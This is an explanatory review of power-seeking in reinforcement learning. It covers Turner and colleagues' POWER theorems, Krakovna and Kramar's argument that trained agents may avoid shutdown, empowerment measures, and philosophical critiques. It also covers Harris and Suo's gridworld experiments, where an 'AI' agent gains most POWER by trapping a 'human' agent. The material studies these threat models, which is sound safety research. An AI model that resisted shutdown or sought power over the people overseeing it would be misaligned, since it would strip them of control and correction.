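# Empirical tests of power-seeking predictions in reinforcement learning agents

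## What the theorems predict about trained agents

Power-seeking, in research on artificial agents, means acting so as to gain or keep the ability to reach many different goals. Examples include staying switched on, gathering resources, and avoiding choices that close off later ones. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that capable agents would tend to act this way because doing so helps achieve almost any final goal. Researchers call this the instrumental convergence thesis, where "instrumental" means useful as a means to some other goal.

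The thesis was mostly an informal argument until Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Their theorems imply that in many environments most reward functions make it best to stay alive and keep options open. But the theorems apply to agents that act optimally, which trained agents seldom do. Experiments in gridworlds (mazes on a grid of squares), Atari games, procedurally generated levels and text games provide evidence on how far the prediction holds for trained agents, although only some of the experimenters had the theorems in mind.

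### A small environment

Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another when the agent takes a given action. Turner and colleagues' first example has eight states, which can be pictured as rooms. The agent has three choices at the start. It can enter a terminal state, which it can never leave and which can represent being switched off, or it can go left or right into a hall with two more rooms beyond it. It cannot return to the start from either side. The agent can stay in either of the two rooms on the right indefinitely, but on the left it can stay only in the lower room, because from the upper room it must move to the lower one on its next step.

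A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number on every time step it spends there. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount rate, γ (gamma), which is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the left-hand hall gives a reward of 1, the lower-right room gives 0.5 and everything else gives nothing. Going left earns the 1 once, a step from now, which is worth γ. Going right earns 0.5 on the second step and every step after that, which is worth 0.5 × γ²/(1 − γ) in total. Going left is therefore better at γ = 0.5 (0.5 versus 0.25), while going right is better at γ = 0.9 (4.05 versus 0.9).

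A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward possible. A computer can find one exactly in an environment this small. The standard method, value iteration, starts with a guess at each state's value and repeatedly updates it using the values of the states one step ahead until the estimates stop changing.

An Atari game has far too many states for that, so researchers train a neural network on experience instead. DQN (deep Q-network), which Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015, trains a network to estimate how much reward each action will bring, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, trains a network that outputs action probabilities directly, and limits how far each update can shift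 them. Both methods produce a policy from a finite amount of experience, and that policy may be optimal, merely good, or bad.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP a goal is a reward function, and the optimal value of a state (the discounted reward that an optimal policy would earn from there) measures how well an agent in that state could do by that goal. So they average the optimal value over a reward distribution, meaning a probability distribution from which one samples reward functions. They then make two corrections. They subtract the reward of the current state, because the agent has no control over being there already, and they rescale, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The result, which they write in capitals, is

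POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

where s is the state, R is a reward function from the distribution, V(s, γ) is the optimal value of s under R, and E is the average over all such R.

In the eight-state example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1. In the terminal state, the agent collects the same reward forever, and the rescaling turns that stream back into a single reward. The average of one uniform draw is 1/2, so the terminal state has a POWER of 1/2 at any discount rate. From the lower-right room, the agent can settle in whichever of the two right-hand rooms has the higher reward. The average of the higher of two uniform draws is 2/3, so the lower-right room has a POWER of 2/3.

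The lower-left room's POWER falls in between. Let a be its reward and b the upper room's reward. If a is larger, the agent stays put and gets a. If b is larger, the agent does best by alternating, collecting b, then a, then b again, which has a rescaled value of (b + γa)/(1 + γ). In both cases the value is (max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ). Averaging over a and b gives (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is 0.588 at γ = 0.9. The agent has about 0.08 less POWER here than in the room on the right because it cannot stay upstairs.

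These scores depend on the reward distribution. If the distribution puts all its weight on one reward function, which gives a reward of 1 in the terminal state and 0 elsewhere, the terminal state has the highest POWER. Optimal agents also need not head for states with high POWER. Turner and colleagues constructed a small environment in which, with rewards drawn from a uniform distribution and γ = 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. But north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the others it is a detour. Measuring movement towards high-POWER states can therefore give different results from measuring which actions most reward functions favour.

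### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on the reward distribution, so a claim about most reward functions needs a way of counting that does not rely on one particular distribution. Turner and colleagues count permutations of a reward function, reassigning its values to the states in every possible order.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting with Pac-Man, the arcade game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They pare it down to three final outcomes. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or with an apple. Let the three outcomes be worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

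| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

The 10 can go to the ghost, the cherry or the apple, and the player has to stay alive to reach either fruit. Only the number of outcomes matters, and dying leads to one while surviving leads to two. So for every ordering in which death is best, swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's or the apple's gives an ordering in which survival is best.

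In general, an action is favoured over another "for most reward functions" when, for any list of reward values, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second. The 2021 theorems apply when the options open after one action contain a copy of the options open after the other. In the eight-state example, swapping each left-hand state with its right-hand counterpart turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it can do on the right, and the right has one extra option, staying in the upper room. Turner and colleagues prove that, at every discount rate, the state with the larger set of options has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. They also prove that, for most of these distributions, the action leading to the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal as the other, provided that no other action from the same state gives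 access to either set.

Exact copies of this kind are rare. Another group of results covers more environments but requires γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward matters. That average depends on where the agent settles, which can be a single state or a repeating cycle. For any single state in which the agent could stay for ever, most reward functions make it at least as good to end up somewhere else. An agent that enters a terminal state stays there, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In the full game of Pac-Man, an immediate death leads to one "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of endings within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them do not resemble the game's score.

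The size of this majority can be calculated for the eight-state example. With uniformly distributed rewards and an agent that cares only about average reward, going right is best for about 47% of reward functions, going left for 29%, and the terminal state, where the agent switches off, for 24%. Because the rewards here are independent draws from a single distribution, permuting them changes nothing, and the theorem becomes an inequality about that distribution. Experimenters who sample rewards this way are testing the theorems where they apply most directly.

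Philosophers have questioned the inference from the count to how any particular agent will behave. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same eight states and imagines an agent that values the terminal state at 3 and nothing else above 2. This agent shuts down, because it acts on the values it has, even though most reshufflings of those values would have it avoid shutdown. The reshufflings matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and that depends on how it learned its values, which the theorems do not model. Thorstad also replaces the terminal state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move through but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reshufflings favour entering it over either wing. Replying that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland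 and being switched off means giving up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

This is a good objection to reading the theorems as forecasts, though it does not refute them. Turner and colleagues partly concede it, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea of instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he defends permutation symmetry as a way to express ignorance about an agent's goals. He adds that the reinforcement learning theorems still assume something substantial about those goals, namely that they amount to a discounted sum of rewards, one per time step. The source of the reward matters a lot for the experiments, because randomly sampled rewards make the permutations equally likely by design, whereas a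 game's score or an objective that a person wrote does not.

### Retargetable decision rules

The 2021 proofs assume an agent that always finds an optimal policy, but Turner and Tadepalli drop that requirement. They treat any decision rule as a function from a set of parameters, such as a reward function, to the probability that the agent ends up in a given set of outcomes. For two sets of outcomes, A and B, the rule is retargetable from A to B if some permutation of the parameters turns every case in which it favours A into a case in which it favours B. If n permutations do this, and no two of them ever produce the same result, then among the permuted versions of any parameter setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, A is the ghost, B is the two fruits and n is 2, which matches the table, where four rows favour the fruits and two favour the ghost.

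Picking the outcome with the most reward is retargetable, but so are much cruder rules. One ignores the reward and picks among the three outcomes at random, so it survives two times in three under any parameters. Another takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1. A rule that always heads for the ghost is not retargetable. An agent with no goal can therefore stay alive more often than not because it is alive in more of the possible endings, so a survival rate means little without a baseline. Picking an ending at random is different from pressing buttons at random, which kills the player quickly in many games.

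For trained agents, the function of interest is the whole training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. Retargetability is a property of that process, and power-seeking is a property of the policies that result. A learning algorithm cannot be retargeted towards outcomes it never discovers. Turner and Tadepalli develop this point using Montezuma's Revenge, a hard Atari game. They speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. If so, agents should tend more strongly to keep their options open as they become more competent, which experimenters can check.

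### From optimal policies to trained ones

Applying the theorems to trained agents requires showing that the environment has the necessary symmetry, that optimal policies for most reward functions then keep options open, and that trained policies do so too. Each claim needs separate evidence.

Whether an environment has the symmetry depends on its transitions, so people can check for it without an agent. In a gridworld, a program can do this by enumerating the states. In a larger game, people have to argue by inspection, and irregular randomness can prevent an exact match between two sets of options. Turner and colleagues list such "almost similar" environments among the cases they leave open.

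Where the symmetry holds exactly, the theorems establish how optimal policies behave, and an experiment can only illustrate the result. Exact computation is useful where the symmetry is approximate, or for measuring the size of a tendency. An experimenter can sample many reward functions, solve each by value iteration and count how many favour survival. This count still describes only optimal policies, because no agent has been trained.

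The 2021 paper left the claim about trained policies to future work. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over, but they cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that advanced AI systems will seek power. Turner repeated the condition in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), writing that the theory predicts power-seeking insofar as learned policies optimise the reward function they were trained on. Learned policies may not do this, because reward changes a network's weights during training, which, as Turner and Tadepalli point out, does not ensure that the network will keep maximising reward in situations it did not encounter in training.

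Limited experience can even reverse which direction gives an agent more power. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five possible endings. The two on the left are easy to find. Of the three on the right, two can each be reached only by a single action out of an astronomically large number. A learner with a realistic amount of experience will have found only the two on the left and one on the right, so going left keeps more options open for it, whereas an optimal agent has more options on the right. Scoring the learner by the POWER of optimal play would count its sensible choice to go left as a failure to seek power.

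Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue that the theorems can apply to trained agents. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, modelled as a reward function drawn at random from all those under which its behaviour in training was optimal. For example, in CoinRun, a platform game whose training levels always have the coin at the far end, both "get the coin" and "get to the end" fit the training data. They then consider a new situation where the agent can choose to shut down and cannot reach any state it saw in training. The rewards of unseen states had no influence on training, so swapping them yields another goal that fits equally well. If the agent would choose shutdown under one goal, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state it can revisit indefinitely gives a goal under which it avoids shutdown,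 provided γ is high enough for the repeat visits to add up. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% for nine states.

Clark (2026) remarks in *The Veto Variable* that this moves the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training but does not remove it, which seems right. Krakovna and Kramar trained no agents. Their simplifying assumptions include that the agent learns a goal at all, that the goal is chosen at random from those compatible with training, and that the new situation is cut off from everything in training. They ask for work on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

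## Ways to measure power in an experiment

To test whether an agent seeks power, experimenters have to choose a numerical measure of power. They have used POWER itself, empowerment (an information-theoretic quantity), estimates of how well an agent could do on other goals, counts of behaviour such as deaths avoided, and labels that people or language models attach to actions. These five measures can disagree even in an environment with eight states.

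### Sampling reward functions

The most direct method is to estimate POWER from its definition. The experimenter writes down the environment's transitions, draws a random reward function, and finds the optimal value of every state by value iteration, then repeats the last two steps for many reward functions. Averaging each state's optimal values and rescaling the average gives an estimate of its POWER. In small deterministic environments with uniform rewards, sampling is unnecessary, and Turner and colleagues published code that computes POWER directly.

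Estimating POWER from a sample of reward functions introduces error. In the lower-right room of the eight-state example, each draw contributes the higher of two uniform numbers, which has a standard deviation of about 0.24. The standard error is therefore about 0.024 with 100 reward functions and 0.0024 with 10,000. True differences between states can be smaller than these errors. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can step back and forth between two states, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, adjacent squares in an open gridworld can differ by no more than 0.01, and larger drops can occur only at steps that the agent cannot immediately undo. Value iteration evaluates every state on the same reward functions, so most of the error cancels in comparisons between neighbours.

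The method requires a complete table of transitions and a separate solution for each reward function, so it can't be used on an Atari game. The result also holds only for optimal play under the chosen reward distribution.

### Attainable utility

In larger environments, experimenters can replace exact solutions with learned ones. Attainable utility is how well an agent could do on a different reward function if it started pursuing that function now. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner uses this measure to make agents more cautious, through a method called attainable utility preservation. It rewards an agent for completing its task and penalises it for changing its ability to complete a range of auxiliary tasks.

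An experimenter can estimate attainable utility by choosing some auxiliary reward functions and training a value function for each. A value function is a table or network that estimates how much of that reward the agent could collect from a given state. The estimate after an action minus the estimate after doing nothing shows how much the action raised or lowered the reward the agent could collect. Turner's penalty treats gains and losses alike, so a measure of power adapted from it has to keep the sign of this difference.

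Each auxiliary reward function requires another value function, which encourages experimenters to use only a few, but a small set can give misleading results. In the eight-state example, a single auxiliary function that gives reward only in the upper-left room would make going right look like a total loss of ability, although the right side has more POWER. Learned estimates are also least reliable in states the agent has seldom visited, which may be the states of most interest, such as those that follow disabling an off switch.

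### Empowerment

Empowerment involves no reward functions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register afterwards. Channel capacity is the most information that a sender can reliably pass through a channel. Here the agent sends a message by choosing among sequences of n actions, and reads it from the state it ends up in:

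empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where A is the sequence of actions, S′ is the later sensor reading, I is their mutual information (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), and the maximum covers every way of choosing the actions at random. In a deterministic world this reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states that the agent can reach in n steps. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so one reachable state gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit and eight give 3. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death.

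A standard illustration of empowerment is a maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of actions, and the experimenter counts the different squares where those sequences end. Ten steps allow almost 10 million sequences. If actions have random effects, counting is not enough, and the experimenter uses the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to search for the best distribution over sequences. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe the result as the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states. They computed it over three steps in a gridworld where a taxi carries a passenger and 20% of moves go in an unintended direction. Central squares generally scored high and corners low, but scores also rose around a waiting passenger, because picking someone up gives the taxi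 another way to affect the world.

Sampling action sequences can reduce the computation needed to measure empowerment, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) introduces one such technique. However, the sample may miss states that only a few sequences reach. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) gives the example of a bridge, where an agent can reach a large region only by making very specific moves at the start.

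In a deterministic world with continuous positions, almost any two action sequences end in slightly different places, so every state can have the maximum empowerment. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to deterministic simulations. But empowerment can still be high where the agent has no choice that matters. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves this by placing K destinations inside a tiny region. Empowerment grows with the logarithm of K, yet any reward that varies smoothly over space is almost the same at every destination.

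Ji and colleagues also distinguish potential empowerment, the most control an agent could exert from a state, from effective empowerment, the control a particular policy exerts. A hiker on a summit with many trails down has high potential empowerment even if she stays there. Researchers working with large environments mostly estimate effective empowerment, which depends on what the agent has learned as well as where it is.

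### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

In the eight-state example, one-step empowerment is easy to work out. From the lower-left room the agent can stay or go upstairs, which makes two next states, or 1 bit. The same is true of the lower-right room. The terminal state leads only to itself, so it scores 0. POWER at γ = 0.9 also puts the terminal state last, but it separates the two rooms:

| State | POWER | One-step empowerment | Two-step empowerment | Discounted empowerment |
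|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 0.500 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Upper-left room | 0.579 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.16 bits |
| Lower-left room | 0.588 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.30 bits |
| Lower-right room | 0.667 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.76 bits |

One-step empowerment is no higher in the upper-left room than when the agent is switched off, because the agent's next move is forced. Two-step empowerment corrects this, but no horizon separates the lower-left room from the lower-right one. An agent in either room can be upstairs or downstairs at any chosen time, and empowerment depends only on where the agent can be at that time, so it does not reflect the fact that the agent on the left cannot stay upstairs.

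The last column uses the definition of potential empowerment adopted by Ji and colleagues. They look at the agent's state at a random stopping time, with probability γ of continuing past each step, and let the agent react to what happens along the way. A place where the agent can stay then counts for more than one it can only visit, and the ordering matches that of POWER. Much of the disagreement with POWER therefore comes from using a fixed horizon.

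Turner and colleagues make the same criticism in an appendix to the 2021 paper, with their own examples. In one environment, a state's empowerment never converges as the horizon grows, because it depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. They also compare two environments whose starting states have equal empowerment at every horizon. In both, the agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a later one. In one of them it can choose the two states independently, so it can collect a reward at each, while in the other it cannot always get both rewards. POWER is higher where the choices are independent. They suggest fixing empowerment by measuring the agent's influence over whole trajectories instead of single states.

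Empowerment and average performance can also rank states differently when actions have random outcomes. Ji and colleagues prove that in finite environments empowerment sets a minimum on an agent's average performance when it must pick among its learned skills for a random reward, but a higher minimum does not guarantee better performance. Suppose that from one state an agent can reach either of two final states with certainty, while from another it can aim at any of three, hitting its target with probability 23/30 and landing on each of the others with probability 7/60. Counting only the final states, empowerment is 1 bit in the two-way case and about 0.57 bits in the three-way case. But under the normally distributed rewards that Ji and colleagues use, the agent does better in the three-way case, averaging about 0.95 against 0.80.

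That reversal depends on their choice of rewards, whose variance increases with the number of final states. With the uniform rewards used for POWER, the two-way and three-way cases are practically tied, at 0.667 and 0.663. Experimenters who want to report that one state is more powerful than another should check that the ranking holds under a different reward distribution.

### Counting and labelling behaviour

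For a neural network playing a large game, the easiest approach is to run it and count outcomes such as deaths avoided, episodes in which it disables an off switch, or items collected. This requires no transition table or sample of reward functions. A rate measured over 100 episodes has a standard error of up to five percentage points. Separately trained agents can also differ, so running one network for more episodes is a poor substitute for training several.

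Counts of how often an agent survives or collects resources can be hard to interpret. If an agent earns a point for every time step it stays alive, then survival is its goal and is little evidence of instrumental convergence. The same is true of collecting coins when coins are the score. A count is better evidence when the thing counted earns no direct reward. Inaction can also be mistaken for a preference to avoid shutdown, since an agent that has learned only to stand still will never walk into a shutdown square.

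The count also has to match the prediction. Turner and colleagues' results for γ = 1 concern where an optimal agent settles, not which states it passes through. Most reward functions will not make a robot stay in the middle of a room forever, but the robot may cross the middle constantly, so counting those visits would not test the prediction. Counting entries to a terminal state avoids this problem.

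Text environments often have no obvious object to count. An experimenter can instead write a definition of power-seeking, ask people or a language model to judge each action against it, and add up the labels. This can capture things that are hard to express as reachable states, such as influence over other characters. People are slower and more expensive than a model, but the model's labels need to be checked against theirs. Raw agreement is a weak check if power-seeking is rare, because two annotators who each label a random 5% of actions as power-seeking will agree about 90% of the time.

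Labels also reflect how an action looks to readers, which may differ from how it affects the agent's options. If an agent's character seizes a throne on the last page of a story, most readers would probably call that power-seeking, even though the agent has no choices left to make.

### Skill and options

Counts and learned value functions come from agents that may be far from optimal. One could also estimate POWER with such agents, by training one on each sampled reward function and averaging the rewards they earn. The estimate depends on how good the agents are as well as on what the environment allows. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery, where one of your possible policies is to buy the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win.

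They define a version of POWER for such cases, replacing the optimal policy for each reward function with the best policy that the agent knows about. Their example is the environment with five endings described earlier, where two of the three on the right are almost impossible to find. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the scores are:

| What the agent knows | At the start | After going left | After going right |
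|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| How to reach the three easy endings | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| How to reach all five endings | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The environment is the same in every row, so the starting state's score rises from 0.50 to 0.83 only because the agent learns more. The better direction also switches from left to right. Comparing two training algorithms by this number would therefore mostly measure their competence. Comparing states for a single agent is safer, but the ranking still describes the options that this agent knows how to use. In a small environment, an experimenter can separate the effects of the environment and the agent's competence by also computing the exact solution, but no exact solution is available for an Atari game.

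Sometimes mixing skill and options is the aim. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure of how much power a *human* has, which an AI system would then try to increase. They treat a goal as reaching some set of states, and estimate the probability that the person would achieve each goal, given their habits, errors and expectations of others. Their formula is

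W = log₂ Σ Pᶻ

where P is the probability of achieving a goal, the sum covers all possible goals, and z (which they write as the Greek letter zeta) sets how strongly the measure favours reliability. A person who can achieve any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, which matches empowerment in a deterministic world.

The choice of z can change a ranking. In the example from Ji and colleagues, treating each final state as a goal and assuming a fully rational person, the two-way case scores 1 bit for any z, while the three-way case scores about 1.2 bits at z = 1 and 0.8 bits at z = 2. Heitzig and Potham favour values above 1 because they want the AI system to reduce uncertainty for people, which is a reasonable design decision based on a judgement about what kind of power matters.

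### Options without a ranking

Tarsney proves that some judgement of this sort is unavoidable. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have to choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and gives it one of the other nine at random. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An "easy to please" agent, which values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, prefers the first position, where its expected value is 1 rather than 0.92. A "hard to please" agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, prefers the second, where its expected value is 0.25 rather than 0.11.

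Permuting the outcomes does not help, because every easy-to-please agent chooses one position and every hard-to-please agent chooses the other. A complete ranking of options by power therefore cannot predict what agents will tend to choose without some knowledge of their goals. POWER with uniform rewards does rank the two positions, giving 0.545 to ruling out and 0.568 to boosting, but only because the uniform distribution assumes something about how satisfied agents usually are.

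This result does not apply to some comparisons. Tarsney observes that if a surviving agent could, by doing nothing, bring about whatever would have followed its destruction, then survival offers the agent at least as much as destruction, whatever its goals. The same holds for a position from which an agent could bring about any outcome with certainty. An experiment on shutdown can come close to the survival case, provided that staying on carries no penalty and the agent does not care about being off for its own sake. Experiments that compare two sets of options that both leave the agent running have no such guarantee, and their results depend more on the measure.

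## POWER computed in gridworld mazes

POWER with uniform rewards ranks every state of a small environment, and the ranking can be drawn as a map. In October 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo of Gladstone AI mapped several gridworlds this way and described the results in three linked posts, ending with *Instrumental convergence* (2022). They wrote that they knew of no earlier experiments on POWER. Turner and colleagues had computed it for small worked examples, but Harris and Suo covered larger environments, compared short-sighted agents with far-sighted ones, and added a second agent.

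### One agent

In these gridworlds an agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. Harris and Suo draw each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and estimate POWER with the sampling method described earlier. They use the words "train" and "learn" for this process, but they solve for every policy exactly and use no neural network.

On a 3 × 3 grid, the centre has the most POWER and the corners have the least. The agent can reach any cell from the centre in two steps, but needs four to go from one corner to the opposite one. When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, so a cell's POWER is roughly the expected highest reward among the cells the agent could occupy next, including its current one. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this is n/(n + 1) for n such cells, which gives 0.75 for a corner (three cells), 0.80 for an edge cell (four)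 and 0.83 for the centre (five).

Their main environment is a maze on a 7 × 7 grid, with 31 open cells. At γ = 0.01, the same arithmetic gives a POWER of about 0.67 for a dead end, 0.75 for a corridor cell and 0.80 for a junction with three exits. Their map has this pattern, and POWER is roughly equal at all the junctions, regardless of location.

At γ = 0.99 the location of a junction matters too. Harris and Suo compare two junctions with the same number of exits. From the first, the agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the bottom-right corner, while from the second it can reach any cell in at most 7. A short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both, but a far-sighted agent has more at the second. The far-sighted agent's POWER is highest in a few cells near the middle. They found the same shift from local junctions to central cells on an irregular 220-cell grid shaped like a robot's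 face, and reported anecdotally that it appears at every scale.

Harris and Suo describe this as POWER concentrating in fewer states as the agent becomes more far-sighted. That is a fair description of the ranking, but the differences between cells shrink towards zero as γ approaches 1. Every cell's POWER approaches 31/32, the expected maximum of 31 uniform draws, because a patient agent can reach the best cell from anywhere. They took the concentration as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete for a few valuable places, though they drew no firm conclusion. The hint is weak in a maze like this one, since a far-sighted agent loses little by starting somewhere else.

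They also state that a state's POWER always rises with γ. This is true in their mazes because the agent can always stand still. The claim is false in the eight-state example, where the upper-left room forces the agent to move on. There, POWER in the lower-left room drops from about 0.67 when γ is near 0 to 0.588 at γ = 0.9.

### Two agents

With two agents, a state's value to one depends on what the other does. If both play optimally against each other, there may be several equilibria with different values, which leaves POWER undefined. Harris and Suo avoid this problem by computing the policies in a fixed order. They call the agents H, for a human, and A, for a powerful AI system, although both are simple gridworld agents.

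1. The AI agent starts with a placeholder policy that picks at random among the available moves.
2. For each reward function drawn for the human agent, the program computes the human agent's optimal policy against this random mover.
3. The program freezes the human agent's policy, draws a reward function for the AI agent, and computes the AI agent's optimal policy against the frozen one.
4. For each starting state, it averages the value that each agent gets when the human agent follows its frozen policy and the AI agent follows its optimal one.

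The human agent never responds to the AI agent's final policy. Harris and Suo chose this order because they assume that people learn much faster than evolution and that powerful AI systems will learn much faster than people, so the slower learner looks stationary to the faster one.

Several commenters on the second post questioned the set-up. One asked whether two agents with identical goals might still fight if neither fully understood the other, since each would want to protect itself to make sure the job got done. The reply conceded that the model offers little insight into imperfect information, because the AI agent knows the human agent's policy completely and the human agent plans as if there were no AI agent. Another asked about chess and Go, where a strong position helps a player deal with an unpredictable opponent. The reply said the model fits these games badly because it could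 only represent a person playing a superintelligent opponent. A third doubted that AI systems would learn so much faster than people in the short term, and the reply agreed that the setting is useful only as a limiting case.

Adding a second agent also changes the rewards. Each agent now has a reward for every pair of positions, rather than for every cell. The 3 × 3 grid has 81 such pairs, and the human agent's reward for standing in a given cell changes whenever the AI agent moves.

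The second post compares different relationships between the agents' goals on the 3 × 3 grid. When both agents always have the same reward function, their POWER is necessarily identical in all 81 states because they collect the same rewards at the same time. In this case, the human agent has slightly more POWER when it is in a corner and the AI agent is in the centre (0.9206) than when the positions are reversed (0.9139). The AI agent's freedom to move is worth more because it plans with full knowledge of what the human agent will do.

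Even when the two reward functions are independent, the correlation between the agents' POWER across the 81 states is about −0.5, so states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

Harris and Suo then mixed the two cases, drawing identical reward functions with some probability and independent ones otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER rose to zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2. They interpret this to mean that the human agent must make a non-trivial effort to align the AI agent's goals with its own. However, at a correlation of 0.2, a fifth of the pairs have identical reward functions and the rest have independent ones. Two agents that agree moderately about everything might behave differently, and Harris and Suo note that the shape of the curve depends strongly on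 how they mix the cases.

### Where the negative correlation comes from

The third post puts the two agents in the 31-cell maze, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 possible pairs of positions. At first the agents can share a cell and cannot block each other. With independent rewards, the correlation between their POWER is −0.54 at γ = 0.1 and −0.32 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.1 the human agent has the most POWER when it is at a junction and the AI agent is in a dead end. The AI agent's POWER is also highest at junctions, but hardly depends on where the human agent is.

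A calculation that looks only one step ahead explains this more simply than a struggle between the agents would. Suppose the human agent is at a three-way junction and can choose from four cells. Its reward will depend on where the AI agent goes next, which it cannot foresee. Each choice is therefore worth the average of several random rewards, one for each cell the AI agent might enter. Averages of more numbers tend to lie closer to 0.5, so the more options the AI agent has, the less the human agent gains by choosing well. The human agent's POWER is about 0.71 if the AI agent is in a dead end, 0.67 if it is in a corridor and 0.65 if it is at another three-way junction. Harris and Suo report 0.680 and 0.653 for a pair of states in which the human agent is in the same cell and the AI agent is in a corridor and at a junction, respectively.

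The AI agent does not face this problem, because it knows the human agent's frozen policy and can predict the human agent's next move exactly. At a horizon of one step, the AI agent's POWER depends only on how many options it has. Combining the two results for the 3 × 3 grid gives a correlation of about −0.6, close to the −0.5 in the second post. At this horizon the AI agent is not exploiting anything, and its moves are as unpredictable to the human agent as a random walker's.

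Much of the negative correlation therefore comes from assigning rewards to pairs of positions. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other, the human agent's POWER would be the same wherever the AI agent was, and vice versa, so the correlation across all 961 pairs would be exactly zero at any γ. Rewarding pairs is defensible, since people care about what others around them are doing. But "independent goals" then means that each agent has strong and arbitrary preferences about where the other one stands, which is a bigger assumption than the phrase suggests.

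Harris and Suo also mention, without giving data, that the choice of placeholder policy in the first step affected results fairly strongly in early tests, and that placeholders with fixed moves tended to leave the human agent more vulnerable. The one-step calculation is consistent with this. If the human agent at a three-way junction had assumed the AI agent would stand still, and the AI agent in fact moved freely from another such junction, the human agent's POWER would be 0.575 instead of 0.65, because it would have optimised for a situation that arises only a quarter of the time.

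### Blocking a corridor

Harris and Suo then added a physical interaction by forbidding the agents from occupying the same cell. This reduces the number of states from 961 to 930 and changes the correlations:

| Correlation between the agents' POWER | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the rule makes the correlation less negative because it lowers both agents' POWER in the same states. When the agents stand next to each other, each loses a possible move, so both have less POWER than in similar cells further apart. In the pair of states described above, the agents are adjacent when the AI agent is in the corridor. The human agent's POWER in that state falls from 0.680 to 0.640, while in the other state it barely changes (0.653 to 0.651), so the ranking of the two states reverses.

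For far-sighted agents, the rule makes the correlation more negative because the maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, where the AI agent can trap the human agent by standing at the exit. The AI agent's POWER is highest in exactly the states where it is in a position to do this, and the human agent's POWER is low in those states. In one of them, the AI agent is two steps from the blocking cell and the human agent is in one of the two cells where it can be trapped.

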